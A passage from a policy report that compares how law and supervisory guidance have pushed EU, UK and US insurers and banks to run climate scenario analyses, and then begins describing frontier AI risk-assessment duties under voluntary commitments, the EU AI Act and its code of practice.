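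It is uncertain how much the legal duty will improve consistency, because Article 45a leaves insurers and supervisors to interpret "material" and "long-term". In July 2025, four years after its opinion, EIOPA listed consistency and comparability among the remaining challenges. The Directive will give every country the same short text, but supervisors could still interpret it differently.

EIOPA's support for legislation was fairly restrained. It had maintained that its opinion only clarified existing law, which makes a new law look less necessary. Its chair, Petra Hielkema, was more positive in The European Actuary's *Looking ahead* (2022), noting that the Commission's proposal would "add two things to what we already have". In a December 2023 speech, EIOPA (2023) welcomed the expected changes, including stronger requirements for scenario analysis, as "steps we have been anticipating".

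Parliament went further than the Commission by proposing to add transition plans to Solvency II, which led to the sustainability risk plans in the final law. ShareAction supports these plans. It has warned that the Commission's "Omnibus" package, which cuts back corporate sustainability rules, could weaken disclosure and its link to plans for reducing emissions.

### How the industry came to accept scenario analysis

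In January 2021, AMICE wanted each insurer to decide for itself whether to analyse future climate risks, and over what period. Its case relied heavily on the word "own" in Own Risk and Solvency Assessment. It argued that an insurer knows its local exposures better than a supervisor does, and that a preset requirement could create "tunnel vision" that hides other risks.

Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, raised a similar objection to EIOPA's application guidance. In *Insurers raise concerns about aspects of EIOPA’s climate change ORSA guidance* (2022), it welcomed the guidance but predicted that the guidance would become a de facto standard, because supervisors could ask insurers to justify any departure from it.

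By September 2023, however, Insurance Europe supported the Commission's proposal to write climate scenario analysis into the ORSA. Its *Solvency II Review* (2023) gives only a brief reason: Solvency II already covered sustainability risks, but some further detail would be useful. The federation may have agreed partly because insurers already had to deal with EIOPA's opinion. Some insurers may also have preferred a short article in a directive to long guidance that supervisors treat as binding. Insurance Europe still complains about guidance being treated this way, and wants to stop EIOPA's published answers to questions from creating "hidden legislation".

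The federation made it a condition that individual insurers' scenario analysis results not be published, arguing that they could confuse readers. A reader could mistake a solvency ratio of 90% under severe warming for the insurer's current ratio. Campaigners can reply that a competent insurer could explain the difference in a sentence, and that outsiders cannot judge how serious a "material exposure" is without the results. The legislators sided with the industry on this point.

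Article 45a also preserves much of the discretion AMICE asked for. Insurers still choose their own thresholds, models and time horizons, but they must now examine any material exposure.

### The campaign against sustainability risk plans

The industry still opposes the plans. Insurance Europe's *Simplification for a more competitive insurance sector* asks legislators to delete them from Article 44, or at least to postpone the technical standards until the various sustainability rules are consistent with one another. The federation's campaign page lists deletion under both prudential rules and sustainability. The Commission has since postponed the standards but left the duty itself in place.

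The main complaint is duplication. GDV's *Avoid new double regulation*, an article by the German insurers' association, describes the plans as costly duplicate structures. GDV argues that insurers must already include all material risks in the ORSA and have been running climate scenarios since 2022. Other EU laws on corporate reporting and due diligence also require climate transition plans.

EIOPA replied that the documents serve different purposes, since the ORSA tests solvency and the plan sets targets and actions. That is true, but it doesn't mean an insurer needs two documents. The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE) took a middle position, supporting the plans but wanting insurers to embed them in existing processes such as the ORSA. This would address much of the industry's complaint and keep the targets. In its full response, AAE (2025) supported scenario analysis for material sustainability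 risks but opposed a standard minimum for those unrelated to climate, because the ORSA should reflect each insurer's own situation.

The Institute of International Finance (IIF, 2025), a global association of financial firms, likewise asked EIOPA to make "substantial changes" to the draft standards. It wanted a narrower scope, less duplication and closer alignment with corporate reporting law. Unlike Insurance Europe and GDV, it asked for changes to the standards rather than to the duty in the Directive.

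The overlap with corporate reporting has since shrunk, because most insurers now fall outside the EU's sustainability reporting standards. But *Simplification with impact*, a German industry position paper from late 2025, argues that the plans would cancel out the relief these insurers have just received. This is a reasonable objection to the burden, but the plan cannot duplicate a corporate report that an insurer no longer writes.

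On cost, Insurance Europe argues that insurers file hundreds of pages of overlapping reports, and that cutting the repetition would save millions that could pay for faster claims handling or climate-resilient products. It does not say how much of this the plans account for, and EIOPA's consultation paper gave no figure either. The federation wants quantitative impact assessments for all new measures. The plans are a good example of why, since nobody has shown that they are expensive or that they are worth the money.

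GDV's final argument is that insurers already have good reason to manage risk well, because they pay for bad risk management out of their own funds. But those funds are limited. Once they run out, policyholders bear the remaining losses, unless a guarantee scheme or the state steps in. Executives may also have retired long before a risk from the 2050s shows up in the accounts.

### Did supervisors call the plans unnecessary?

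*Simplification with impact* also claims that the "supervisors themselves" have stated that the plans are not needed for proper supervision of climate risks. If true, this would make the case for deleting the plans much stronger, but the paper does not name a supervisor or cite a document.

The most likely origin is a remark Hielkema made in June 2023, which GDV quotes under a heading about EIOPA's early concerns. Legislators were still negotiating, and the proposal was for "transition plans for prudential purposes". Hielkema listed recently introduced rules, including the ORSA changes and corporate reporting, and said, "Let's use the information we have today". She wanted to see what that information would bring and monitor how it worked.

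This was a request to wait before adding another requirement, not a finding that supervisors could do their job without the plans, though the industry can fairly cite it as a sign of doubt. EIOPA's later statements were also more supportive of a requirement. In the December 2023 speech, it said the steps it had been anticipating included a requirement for insurers to assess the financial risks of the transition. In October 2024, EIOPA (2024) told Parliament that it was working on transition plans under the revised Directive and that sustainability had to be further integrated into the rules. Two months later it argued for binding standards. Supervisors elsewhere may have been more sceptical in private, but the paper contains no evidence of that.

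Hielkema's reason for waiting has also become weaker. She wanted to rely on the information that companies would produce under other sustainability laws, but the EU has since exempted many companies from producing it. By September 2025, EIOPA supported simpler rules but insisted in *Managing climate risk while balancing calls for regulatory simplification* (2025) that simplification "cannot be at any cost".

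*Simplification with impact* says that the Commission acknowledged the problem of overlap by postponing the standards, and counts this as a second official endorsement. But the Commission's stated concern was its own workload.

### Using one duty as a reason to drop another

The German paper also argues that the plans should be deleted because the ORSA already requires insurers to analyse long-term climate scenarios, so a separate plan adds nothing. In less than five years, the industry had gone from resisting an expectation of scenario analysis to using the legal duty to argue against the plans. An insurer may sincerely think that one climate exercise is useful and two are excessive, but the argument works only as long as the scenario duty covers the insurers in question.

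The same paper's proposals would considerably reduce that coverage. It estimates that only around 40 German insurers, 15% by number and less than 1% by assets, could qualify as small and non-complex, and calls this too few. It therefore proposes raising the size limits from €100 million to €500 million in non-life premiums and from €1 billion to €3 billion in life technical provisions. The hypothetical property insurer with €400 million in premiums would then pass the size test. If it also met the other criteria, it would no longer have to run the scenarios that revealed its 90% solvency ratio. With the plans also removed, only the materiality assessment and the general ORSA duties would remain.

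The paper also proposes exempting more insurers from Solvency II altogether, for example those with up to €100 million in premiums and €500 million in technical provisions. The hypothetical flood mutual, with €80 million in premiums, might then not even have to do the materiality assessment.

At a forum in September 2023, an official had described a more cautious approach. According to the summary in Eurofi's *Global and Solvency II insurance frameworks* (2023), the French position was to be ambitious on sustainability while watching for consistency with existing rules in other sectors. That position would favour merging overlapping documents over removing the duty to produce them.

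### Extra capital for fossil fuel assets

A third group argues that the debate about scenarios and plans misses the main weakness, which is that an insurer can analyse its climate risks, report an alarming result to its supervisor and still hold the same capital. The legislators partly anticipated this complaint by asking EIOPA whether investments linked to environmental or social harm should have their own capital treatment. Insurance Europe supported the inquiry, provided that any conclusion rested on evidence that these investments carry different risks.

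EIOPA's *Final Report on the Prudential Treatment of Sustainability Risks for Insurers* (2024) recommended higher capital charges for fossil fuel investments. A charge is roughly the share of an investment's value that an insurer could lose in a very bad year, under the standard formula's assumptions. EIOPA proposed adding up to 17 percentage points to the existing charge for stocks. For bonds, it proposed raising the charge by up to 40% of its existing level, so a charge of 10% would become at most 14%.

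The effect on the hypothetical property insurer shows the scale. Suppose that its €100 million of carbon-intensive holdings all count as fossil fuel investments, with €40 million in shares charged at 39% and €60 million in bonds charged at 10%:

| | Holding | Charge before | Charge after | Extra capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares | €40 million | 39% | 56% | €6.8 million |
| Bonds | €60 million | 10% | 14% | €2.4 million |

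The insurer's capital requirement would rise from €200 million to at most €209.2 million, and its solvency ratio would fall from 180% to 172% at worst. The actual fall would be smaller, because the standard formula assumes that an insurer's risks will not all cause their most severe losses at the same time.

The effect on most real insurers would be even smaller. The rating agency Fitch calculated that the surcharges would lower average solvency ratios by less than one percentage point in most countries, according to Insurance Business' *Fitch reveals the impact of fossil fuel surcharges on insurer ratings*. Norway had the largest average fall, at 1.73 points, followed by Italy at 1.34. These figures make it difficult to argue that insurers could not afford the surcharges, but they also suggest that the surcharges alone would not change the industry's finances much.

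EIOPA reported that several respondents to its consultation wanted insurers to deal with fossil fuel risk in the ORSA rather than through capital requirements. Others supported a surcharge, and some wanted one larger than EIOPA had proposed.

The disagreement was partly about evidence. Opponents of forward-looking models said that the models' assumptions could bias the results and that capital charges should be based on historical data. Supporters replied that historical data do not sufficiently capture how climate risks develop. EIOPA noted that older price data may miss transition risk because climate goals such as those of the Paris Agreement are fairly recent. It used both kinds of analysis, but based its policy conclusions on historical data and used the models as a check. This cautious choice makes its finding of higher risk more persuasive than a model result alone would have been.

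Another objection was that a surcharge would count transition risk twice if rating agencies already account for it, because the charge on a bond depends on its credit rating. EIOPA acknowledged that agencies had downgraded some companies over transition risk but found no clear evidence that they did so systematically. *Prudential treatment of sustainability risks*, by the investors' federation BETTER FINANCE, offered a reason: EU rules require rating agencies to support their methods with historical evidence, which a future transition cannot yet provide. Symon of the campaign group Finance Watch similarly told Euronews (2024) that insurers "base their analysis on extrapolating the past".

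EU authorities did not all agree on a surcharge. *EU insurers should get capital hikes for fossil fuel exposure, watchdog says* (Carlson, 2024) notes that the EBA had advised in 2023 against higher charges for banks' polluting loans or lower charges for climate-friendly ones. A later exercise by the EU's financial authorities found that transition risks alone were unlikely to threaten financial stability, although they could add to losses in a wider economic shock. That weakens the case for urgency, but not necessarily the case for a surcharge, which is meant to protect each insurer's customers, including those of an insurer with unusually large oil holdings.

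Campaigners wanted the Commission to act quickly. Caroline Metz of ShareAction admitted that EIOPA's decision "may seem minor in light of the climate emergency", but thought its effects could be far-reaching. In February 2025, five experts and 17 organisations, including Finance Watch, ShareAction and WWF, asked the financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, for a targeted review of Solvency II that year. Their letter, *Swift action needed to address fossil fuel risks to financial stability* (2025), argued that capital rules which underprice fossil fuel risk encourage insurers to invest too much in these assets, and that this makes both an abrupt transition and severe warming more likely, with losses that could spread well beyond insurers' portfolios.

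The weak point in this argument is that the incentive is small. A surcharge that moves the average solvency ratio by less than a percentage point will probably not redirect much investment. The surcharge is easier to defend as a correction to the measurement of risk, which is how EIOPA presented it.

It also would not address the largest risk in either hypothetical example. The flood mutual invests mostly in government bonds and would pay nothing extra. Several respondents wanted EIOPA to consider the emissions of insured objects, but EIOPA knew of no evidence that an object's emissions raise claims on it. A coal plant's emissions, for example, do not make that plant more likely to flood.

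The Commission has neither accepted nor rejected the advice. In a recital to the delegated regulation it adopted in October 2025, it promises to assess with EIOPA how insurers manage fossil fuel risks and, "where appropriate", to consider amendments, taking into account EIOPA's report and the rules for banks. The recital sets no deadline, and the reference to banks may favour the status quo, given the EBA's advice. The Commission does not appear to have proposed the surcharges since.

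The Commission moved to loosen capital requirements in general, however. The same recitals call some existing requirements overly conservative, and the Commission's stated aim is to remove "unjustified layers of prudence" so that insurers can invest more in the economy. EIOPA (2025) called this a political decision and warned Parliament in November 2025 that the combined changes might increase risks for individual companies. Insurers will start their mandatory climate analyses just as their overall capital requirements fall.

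### Two questions of fact

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much cost is acceptable for protection against distant losses, but two are largely factual. The first is whether EIOPA's guidance alone changed what insurers did, which matters because GDV's case depends on insurers having improved their climate analysis before any law required it. The second is whether a duty in a directive will last longer than a supervisor's expectation, as supporters of legislation assume. The attempt to delete the sustainability risk plans before they apply is a reason to check that assumption.

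## Whether law achieved more than guidance

Large European insurers appear to use climate scenarios much more than they did before EIOPA's 2021 opinion. They changed before Article 45a applied, so they didn't need a legal duty in force to start. However, they knew for almost the whole period that one was coming, so it is hard to say how much of the change the opinion caused. There is less evidence on whether law lasts longer than guidance, and most of it comes from comparing regulators whose circumstances differ in much more than the type of rule they chose.

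### EIOPA's two surveys

For its baseline, EIOPA asked national supervisors to review insurers' 2019 ORSAs. Supervisors in all 30 countries of the European Economic Area replied, covering 1,682 insurers that held over 80% of the market by premiums for non-life insurance and by assets for life insurance. EIOPA reported that at most 13% of the ORSAs, or about 220, referred to climate scenarios. The true figure was probably lower, because many supervisors also counted ORSAs that discussed climate risk without using a scenario.

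Some insurers might have been doing this work but reporting it elsewhere, so 23 supervisors also checked other documents, such as annual and sustainability reports, from 820 insurers. They found references to climate scenarios in no more than 10% of them.

The 2019 date partly supports AMICE's complaint about this survey, because EIOPA gave its first advice only that September and most insurers had little or no time to react. But the date also makes the 13% a good measure of what insurers did before they had much advice.

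In its second survey, a 2024 monitoring exercise, EIOPA found that most insurers in the sample now included climate scenarios in their ORSAs and considered both physical and transition risks. Many quantified the impact, and a growing number linked the results to management actions. EIOPA called this a "clear and very positive shift" but did not publish a percentage.

| | Baseline survey | Monitoring exercise |
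| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 2019 ORSAs | Exercise carried out in 2024 |
| Share of insurers covered | About 75% | About 26% |
| Share of the market covered | Over 80% | About 85% |
| ORSAs with climate scenarios | At most 13% | "Most insurers" |

The second sample leaves out most small insurers, and its average insurer had about three times the market share of the average insurer in the first. Large insurers can more easily afford climate modellers and were probably ahead in 2019 too, so some of the apparent rise may come from the change in sample.

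If 13% of all insurers used climate scenarios in 2019, and all of them were large enough to be in the 2024 sample, they would have made up half of that sample, which covered 26% of insurers. EIOPA could then have found that most insurers in the sample used scenarios even if hardly any had changed what they did.

Those assumptions are extreme. The 13% is an upper limit, some of the early users were surely small, and EIOPA also found that the analyses had become better and deeper. The increase among large insurers was almost certainly real, but nobody can work out its size from the published figures. The exercise provides almost no evidence about the other 74% of insurers, which hold about 15% of the market. EIOPA acknowledged that it may need to do more work on smaller firms.

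### Other reasons for the increase

Insurers faced some prospect of binding rules from the start, since EIOPA mentioned the Commission's draft delegated regulation and its review of Solvency II in the opinion. By the time of the monitoring exercise, the delegated regulation already applied and the legislators had provisionally agreed on the amending Directive.

An insurer that built its first climate scenarios in 2023 could have been following the opinion, complying with the delegated regulation or preparing for Article 45a. It would probably have done much the same work in each case. All insurers in the EU were also subject to the same three texts, so no group received only the guidance.

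Corporate reporting law gave some insurers another reason to analyse climate scenarios. *Aktuelle CSRD-Berichterstattung*, by the accounting firm PwC, examines insurers' reports under the EU's sustainability reporting rules. Most of these insurers say they reuse the scenarios from their ORSA. Large insurers may therefore have built one set of scenarios for both purposes.

Losses from bad weather may also have made insurers' boards more willing to look at climate scenarios. The storm "Bernd" brought extremely heavy rain to Germany in the summer after the opinion. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, later surveyed 176 insurers exposed to natural catastrophes and reported a further rise in losses from the storm. Italian insurers had over €7 billion in climate-related claims in 2023, more than three times their average over the previous five years, according to Born2Invest.

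Some insurers would have started anyway. In their 2019 ORSAs, several said they were already working on quantitative scenario analysis or intended to. The IIF, an industry body whose members include large insurers, reports that many run climate scenarios voluntarily as part of their own risk management. The IIF has an interest in saying so, but the 2019 ORSAs give its claim some support.

### What national supervisors found

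The German evidence is the most useful because it shows when insurers started. According to BaFin's *Fine-tuning climate scenarios* (2023), only 25% of insurers used climate stress tests and scenario analyses to measure sustainability risks at the end of 2021, eight months after the opinion. This is almost twice EIOPA's 13%, but the German figure covers one country and isn't limited to the ORSA, so the difference doesn't show that use grew.

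German insurers were preparing to do more. In February 2022 their association, GDV, published *Klimawandelszenarien im ORSA*, a guide to climate scenarios in the ORSA. In the subtitle, GDV describes it as a set of approaches to implementing "supervisory requirements", although EIOPA's opinion was not binding. That June, a risk manager at the reinsurer Deutsche Rück told a research meeting that insurers were due to consider climate scenarios in their ORSA reports for the first time that year. Koch (2022), in *Accounting for climate-change scenarios in the ORSA*, adds that BaFin had raised the subject repeatedly.

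The timing of GDV's guide is probably the best evidence that guidance worked. GDV published it six months before the delegated regulation applied and almost five years before Article 45a will apply. Insurers that cared only about complying with the new law could have waited. The more immediate pressure seems to have come from their supervisor, BaFin, although insurers may have taken BaFin more seriously because they expected legislation.

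Luxembourg's insurance supervisor also found a significant improvement in how insurers considered climate risks in their 2022 ORSA reports, according to Mondaq, and by 2023 it had begun its first audit measures. The improvement came after the opinion and long before Article 45a applies. Without a published percentage, Luxembourg is difficult to compare with Germany.

Running a scenario is easier than using it. BaFin's *How sustainable is Germany's insurance industry?* (March 2022) concluded from a survey that insurers were on the right track but had a long way to go. More than three years later, Auert-Bohlander, Buck and Wienstroer (2025) reported in *Considerable room for improvement* that physical climate risks were still far from fully integrated into risk management. Their study covered the whole financial sector, so insurers may have been doing better than average.

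### Similar exposures, different conclusions

The monitoring exercise also showed that, in several cases, insurers in countries with comparable exposures reached different conclusions about whether climate risk was material. EIOPA thought differences in their risk profiles did not fully explain this. It suggested that insurers might be using different thresholds and methods or making different amounts of effort, and that poor data probably contributed. It did not name the countries or say how large the differences were.

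These differences also affect the headline result, because insurers without material climate risk are not expected to run scenarios under the opinion. If few insurers in a country run them, the country may have little climate risk, or its insurers may set high materiality thresholds that the supervisor accepts.

After three years, guidance had not produced consistent assessments. Article 45a may not either, since it also lets each insurer set the threshold. EIOPA's plan to hold workshops where supervisors compare their methods may do as much for consistency as the new article.

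Progress was also slow on long time horizons, the part of the opinion that departed most from insurers' normal practice. Many insurers still struggled to look beyond the usual ORSA period because of missing data, uncertain models and a mismatch with business planning. Insurers had given similar reasons in 2019. Guidance seems to have been more effective at getting them to add climate scenarios to the ORSA than at getting them to look decades ahead. In September 2025, with the legal duty approaching, EIOPA still saw room to strengthen its guidance on long-term scenarios.

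### Six years of guidance in the UK

The UK comes closest to a test of guidance with no legislation expected to follow. Article 45a will not apply there because the UK has left the EU. Its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has relied on supervisory statements, which set expectations rather than rules. The PRA published its first statement on climate risk in April 2019 and began supervising firms against it in January 2022.

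When the PRA consulted on a replacement in April 2025, its *Enhancing banks’ and insurers’ approaches to managing climate-related risks* (2025) reported that most insurers ran several climate scenarios covering a range of risks and time horizons. Insurers included the scenarios in the ORSA, but there was "limited evidence" that they otherwise used the results in decisions. Non-life insurers often studied floods, storms and lawsuits but very rarely considered how the transition would affect their investments or underwriting. Many insurers left out extreme outcomes and tipping points.

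Banks had made less progress. None had fully put scenario analysis into operation, and many considered climate risk immaterial without having assessed it properly. Across both sectors, the PRA saw "a substantial gap" between what firms could do and what they needed to do.

UK insurers therefore seem to have adopted scenarios about as widely as large EU insurers, without the prospect of a law like Article 45a. This suggests that guidance alone can get most insurers to run scenarios. The comparison is rough, though, because "most" could mean 55% in one place and 95% in the other. The PRA also supervises insurers directly, whereas EIOPA mainly works through national supervisors. The Bank of England had also run its own climate scenario exercise, and UK-listed companies had to follow climate disclosure rules.

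The PRA's explanation for the remaining gap contains an argument for law. A panel that reviews its cost-benefit analyses asked why profit-seeking firms would not already manage climate risk well. The PRA replied that firms lack information, that most losses lie in the future, and that a firm paying for better analysis now bears a cost its competitors may avoid. A binding duty reduces the last problem by making competitors pay too. Guidance can have the same effect within one country if the supervisor applies it evenly, and the PRA decided to keep using guidance.

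The replacement statement took effect on 3 December 2025, about seven months after the consultation began. The consultancy Milliman (2026) counts 140 paragraphs in it, up from 32 in the previous one. The PRA gave firms until 3 June 2026 to review where they fell short and plan how to catch up, but they did not have to finish the work by then. By comparison, the EU will have taken more than five years to go from the Commission's proposal to applying Article 45a.

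The PRA also made several expectations easier to meet after consultation. Firms can now choose between a sensitivity analysis and a reverse stress test, which looks for a scenario that would make their business fail. They can also rely more on narrative scenarios for distant decades. The PRA received 59 responses, none of which challenged the case for regulatory action, and several respondents preferred its principles to more prescriptive rules. The PRA's flexibility may partly explain this agreement.

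*Climate risk under the clock*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the PRA expanded its guidance while the government was emphasising economic growth over green targets. Guidance can therefore survive weaker political support, at least when an independent supervisor wants to keep it.

For some small insurers, the UK's guidance is more demanding than EU law. The PRA notes that firms of any size can have significant climate exposure, and it lets smaller ones use simpler tools. Article 45a exempts the hypothetical flood mutual from running scenarios, but the PRA would expect it to analyse its flood risk seriously.

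### The US withdraws its principles

In the United States, federal guidance to banks on climate risk lasted less than two years. In October 2023, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued joint principles for managing climate-related financial risk at institutions with more than $100 billion in assets. The principles took almost as long to prepare as they lasted, since the OCC had published its first draft in December 2021.

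The OCC withdrew from the interagency principles on climate-related financial risk on 31 March 2025. In October, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC announced that they were rescinding the principles. Their *Rescission of Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management for Large Financial Institutions* gives two reasons: existing standards already required banks to manage all material risks, and separate climate principles could distract banks from other risks.

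Politics probably mattered too. Bloomberg Government's *Fed, FDIC Withdraw Climate-Related Financial Risk Standards* (2025) reports that the withdrawal followed pressure from President Donald Trump and Republican lawmakers. Green Central Banking's *US banking regulators withdraw climate risk principles* (2025) reports that critics called it politically motivated.

The agencies could withdraw the principles without an act of Congress. They noted that neither the principles nor their withdrawal created any rights or obligations for banks. Removing Article 45a would take more than a change of leadership at a few agencies. The Commission would have to propose the change, Parliament and the Council would have to agree to it, and member states would then have to amend their own laws.

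A US statute might not have survived either. A government with a majority in Congress might have repealed it, or supervisors could have stopped enforcing it. The agencies also don't forbid banks to consider climate risk, so banks that found scenario analysis useful may have continued it. The episode shows how easily supervisors can withdraw guidance, but not what banks did afterwards. It also concerns banks, whereas US insurers answer mainly to state supervisors.

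### EU banks: the law first, then the guidelines

EU banks have had a statutory duty similar to the one insurers will get since 11 January 2026. Article 87a of the Capital Requirements Directive, the main EU law on supervising banks, requires supervisors to ensure that banks test their resilience to the long-term effects of environmental, social and governance factors. Banks must use baseline and adverse scenarios and begin with climate. Here too, guidance came before the law. The European Central Bank published a guide on climate risks for banks in November 2020.

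Article 87a differs from Article 45a in ways that could affect consistency. It requires credible scenarios based on those of international organisations, though it does not prescribe temperatures. It also requires the EBA to write guidelines on how to set the scenarios, including their assumptions and time horizons. Article 45a has no equivalent requirement.

The EBA published those guidelines, *Guidelines on environmental scenario analysis*, in November 2025. They separate short-term stress tests, which check whether a bank has enough capital and liquidity, from longer-term analysis of its business model. They are narrower than the law because the EBA left out social and governance factors, for which it considered the data and methods too immature.

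The EBA's guidelines also apply later than the law. Linklaters' *EBA publishes final guidelines on environmental scenarios analysis* reports that the EBA moved their start from 11 January 2026 to 1 January 2027 to give banks more time. This leaves almost a year in which banks must use credible scenarios but the criteria for choosing them do not yet apply. Banks can still read the final text during that time, and the EBA encouraged the more advanced ones to keep working towards it.

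Supervisors are now committing themselves to the guidelines. For example, FIN-FSA's *EBA Guidelines on environmental scenario analysis* (2026) confirms that Finland's supervisor will comply.

Insurers have less certainty about their sustainability risk plans, because the Commission has postponed the technical standards until at least October 2027 without fixing a new date. In both sectors, the EU kept the duty in the Directive while delaying the detailed text beneath it:

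| Firms | Main text on climate risk | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK banks and insurers | PRA statement from 2019 | The PRA replaced it with a longer one in 2025 |
| Large US banks | Joint principles from 2023 | The agencies rescinded them in 2025 |
| EU banks | Directive, applying since January 2026 | The duty remains; the EBA delayed its guidelines by almost a year |
| EU insurers (sustainability risk plans) | Directive, applying from January 2027 | The duty remains; the Commission postponed the standards |

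This gives only a little support to the view that law lasts longer. The EU duties are too new to have proved durable, and insurers are still campaigning to delete the plans. EU legislators have also cut back other duties they recently created, by removing most insurers from the scope of the sustainability reporting standards. The UK and US both chose guidance, which the UK later strengthened and the US withdrew. Political support and the independence of supervisors probably explain more of that difference than legal form does.

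### Evidence that could settle the matter

ORSAs are not public, so only supervisors can properly measure what the legal duty adds. The easiest way to improve the evidence would be for EIOPA to follow the same insurers over time. National supervisors have for years received ORSAs from the insurers in EIOPA's 2024 sample. They could count how many of those insurers used climate scenarios in 2019, 2024 and 2028, and add a random sample of smaller insurers. This would show how much practice changed, though not why.

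Comparing insurers on either side of the exemption for small and non-complex firms could help show whether the law had an effect beyond that of the 2021 opinion. Non-life insurers with premiums just above €100 million must run scenarios from 2027 if their climate exposure is material, while otherwise similar firms just below that limit can use the exemption. Both groups have been subject to the opinion.

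Suppose 40% of the insurers with material exposure in each group used long-term scenarios in their 2026 ORSAs. If the share rose to 80% above the limit and 45% below it by 2029, the legal duty would appear to have added about 35 percentage points. If it rose to 75% in both groups, guidance and other pressures would probably have been enough. If it fell to 20% below the limit, the exemption might have led small insurers to stop, and the gap between the groups would then overstate the duty's benefit.

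Such a study would have problems, because an insurer might keep its premiums below €100 million to stay exempt, and the exemption comes with other relief that could affect its behaviour. EIOPA would also have to combine data from many countries, since few insurers in any one country will be close to the limit. The study should still be more informative than another comparison of all insurers before and after 2027.

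Late implementation could provide a second test. If some countries miss the deadline of 29 January 2027, their insurers will remain under the older rules for a while, and supervisors could compare those insurers' 2027 ORSAs with ORSAs from countries that were on time. But late governments may also have less active supervisors, so the comparison would need to account for any difference in trends between the two groups before the deadline.

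Existing surveys would help separate a sudden change in 2027 from a trend already under way. Italy's supervisor surveys insurers every year about natural disaster and sustainability risks, and its third survey covered 89 companies. If it asks the same questions about scenarios before and after 2027, the results could show whether scenario use jumps when the duty begins. The PRA's findings on UK insurers could serve as a comparison if it publishes percentages.

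Researchers outside the supervisory system will have less information, but from 2028 they will be able to calculate the share of insurers in each country that publicly report a material climate exposure. If that share still varies widely between countries with similar flood risk, the law will not have solved the inconsistency that EIOPA found. The public reports will not show whether insurers looked decades ahead or whether their boards acted on the results, so supervisors would need to record both when they review ORSAs.

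Durability will take longer to judge. One test for guidance is whether large US banks still run climate scenarios several years after the agencies withdrew their principles. If most do, guidance can create habits that continue after it is withdrawn. The best test for Article 45a would be a future Commission and Parliament that wanted to weaken it, which may not happen for many years.

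## Existing duties to assess frontier AI risk

At the start of 2023, no EU or US law specifically required a developer to assess the risks of a frontier AI model. EU and Californian law now do, and New York's will from 1 January 2027. The US federal government also has a testing scheme, which is voluntary on paper. These are the main dates:

| Date | Step | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make safety promises at the White House | Voluntary |
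| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul | Voluntary |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Binding, but its duties on frontier models start a year later |
| 10 July 2025 | The EU code of practice appears | Voluntary way to show compliance |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties on frontier models apply | Binding, but the Commission cannot yet impose fines |
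| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Binding |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs an order on early government access to models | Voluntary |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | Fines become possible |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Binding |

### Voluntary commitments and company frameworks

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would have new models tested internally and externally before release. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to assess risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to hold a model back if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company also promised to publish, by February 2025, a framework explaining how it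 would do this.

Some AI companies had already published frameworks for managing these risks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that December. These frameworks typically name dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards the company will apply once a model has them.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own thresholds, tests and timetable, and can rewrite them. Some signatories missed the February 2025 deadline and faced no penalty. Unlike EIOPA's 2021 opinion, which was also non-binding, the commitments had no supervisor to oversee them.

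Laws now influence the frameworks in turn. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU code of practice and also on California's law. The commitments now matter less, at least for the large developers those laws cover.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act puts heavier duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" than on other model providers. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, whatever the developer's revenue.

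Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, gives providers four duties. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should evaluate a model particularly before it first goes on the market, and continue to assess risks afterwards.

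Like Article 45a of Solvency II, Article 55 does not specify most of the method. But it lets providers rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a formal European standard exists. Independent experts drafted that code for the Commission. It came out about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and 23 days before the duties began to apply.

### The code of practice

The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turns Article 55 into a procedure. Before releasing a model, a signatory:

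1. identifies the systemic risks that could stem from it;
2. develops scenarios for each risk;
3. tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm;
4. decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin;
5. adds safeguards and repeats the process if they are not.

The scenarios resemble those in Article 45a, but the code doesn't prescribe their content and requires only that their number and detail be "appropriate". The third step requires more than insurance law, which lets an insurer analyse a 3.2°C scenario without saying how likely it is. In practice the difference may be small, because the code accepts a qualitative rating such as "moderate" as an estimate.

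The fourth step differs most from the insurance rules, because a signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable may not proceed until it has reduced them. Article 45a lets an insurer carry on as before, however bad its result. But the signatory writes the acceptance criteria itself. It must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A lenient signatory could still set its tiers too high, as an insurer could with its materiality threshold.

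The timetable is much faster than in insurance, and no part of the exercise requires signatories to look decades ahead. They update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one is less than a month away. They review their overall framework at least once a year, taking into account how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached.

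The AI Office receives the framework and the model reports without redactions, unless national security law requires them, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. Developers publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

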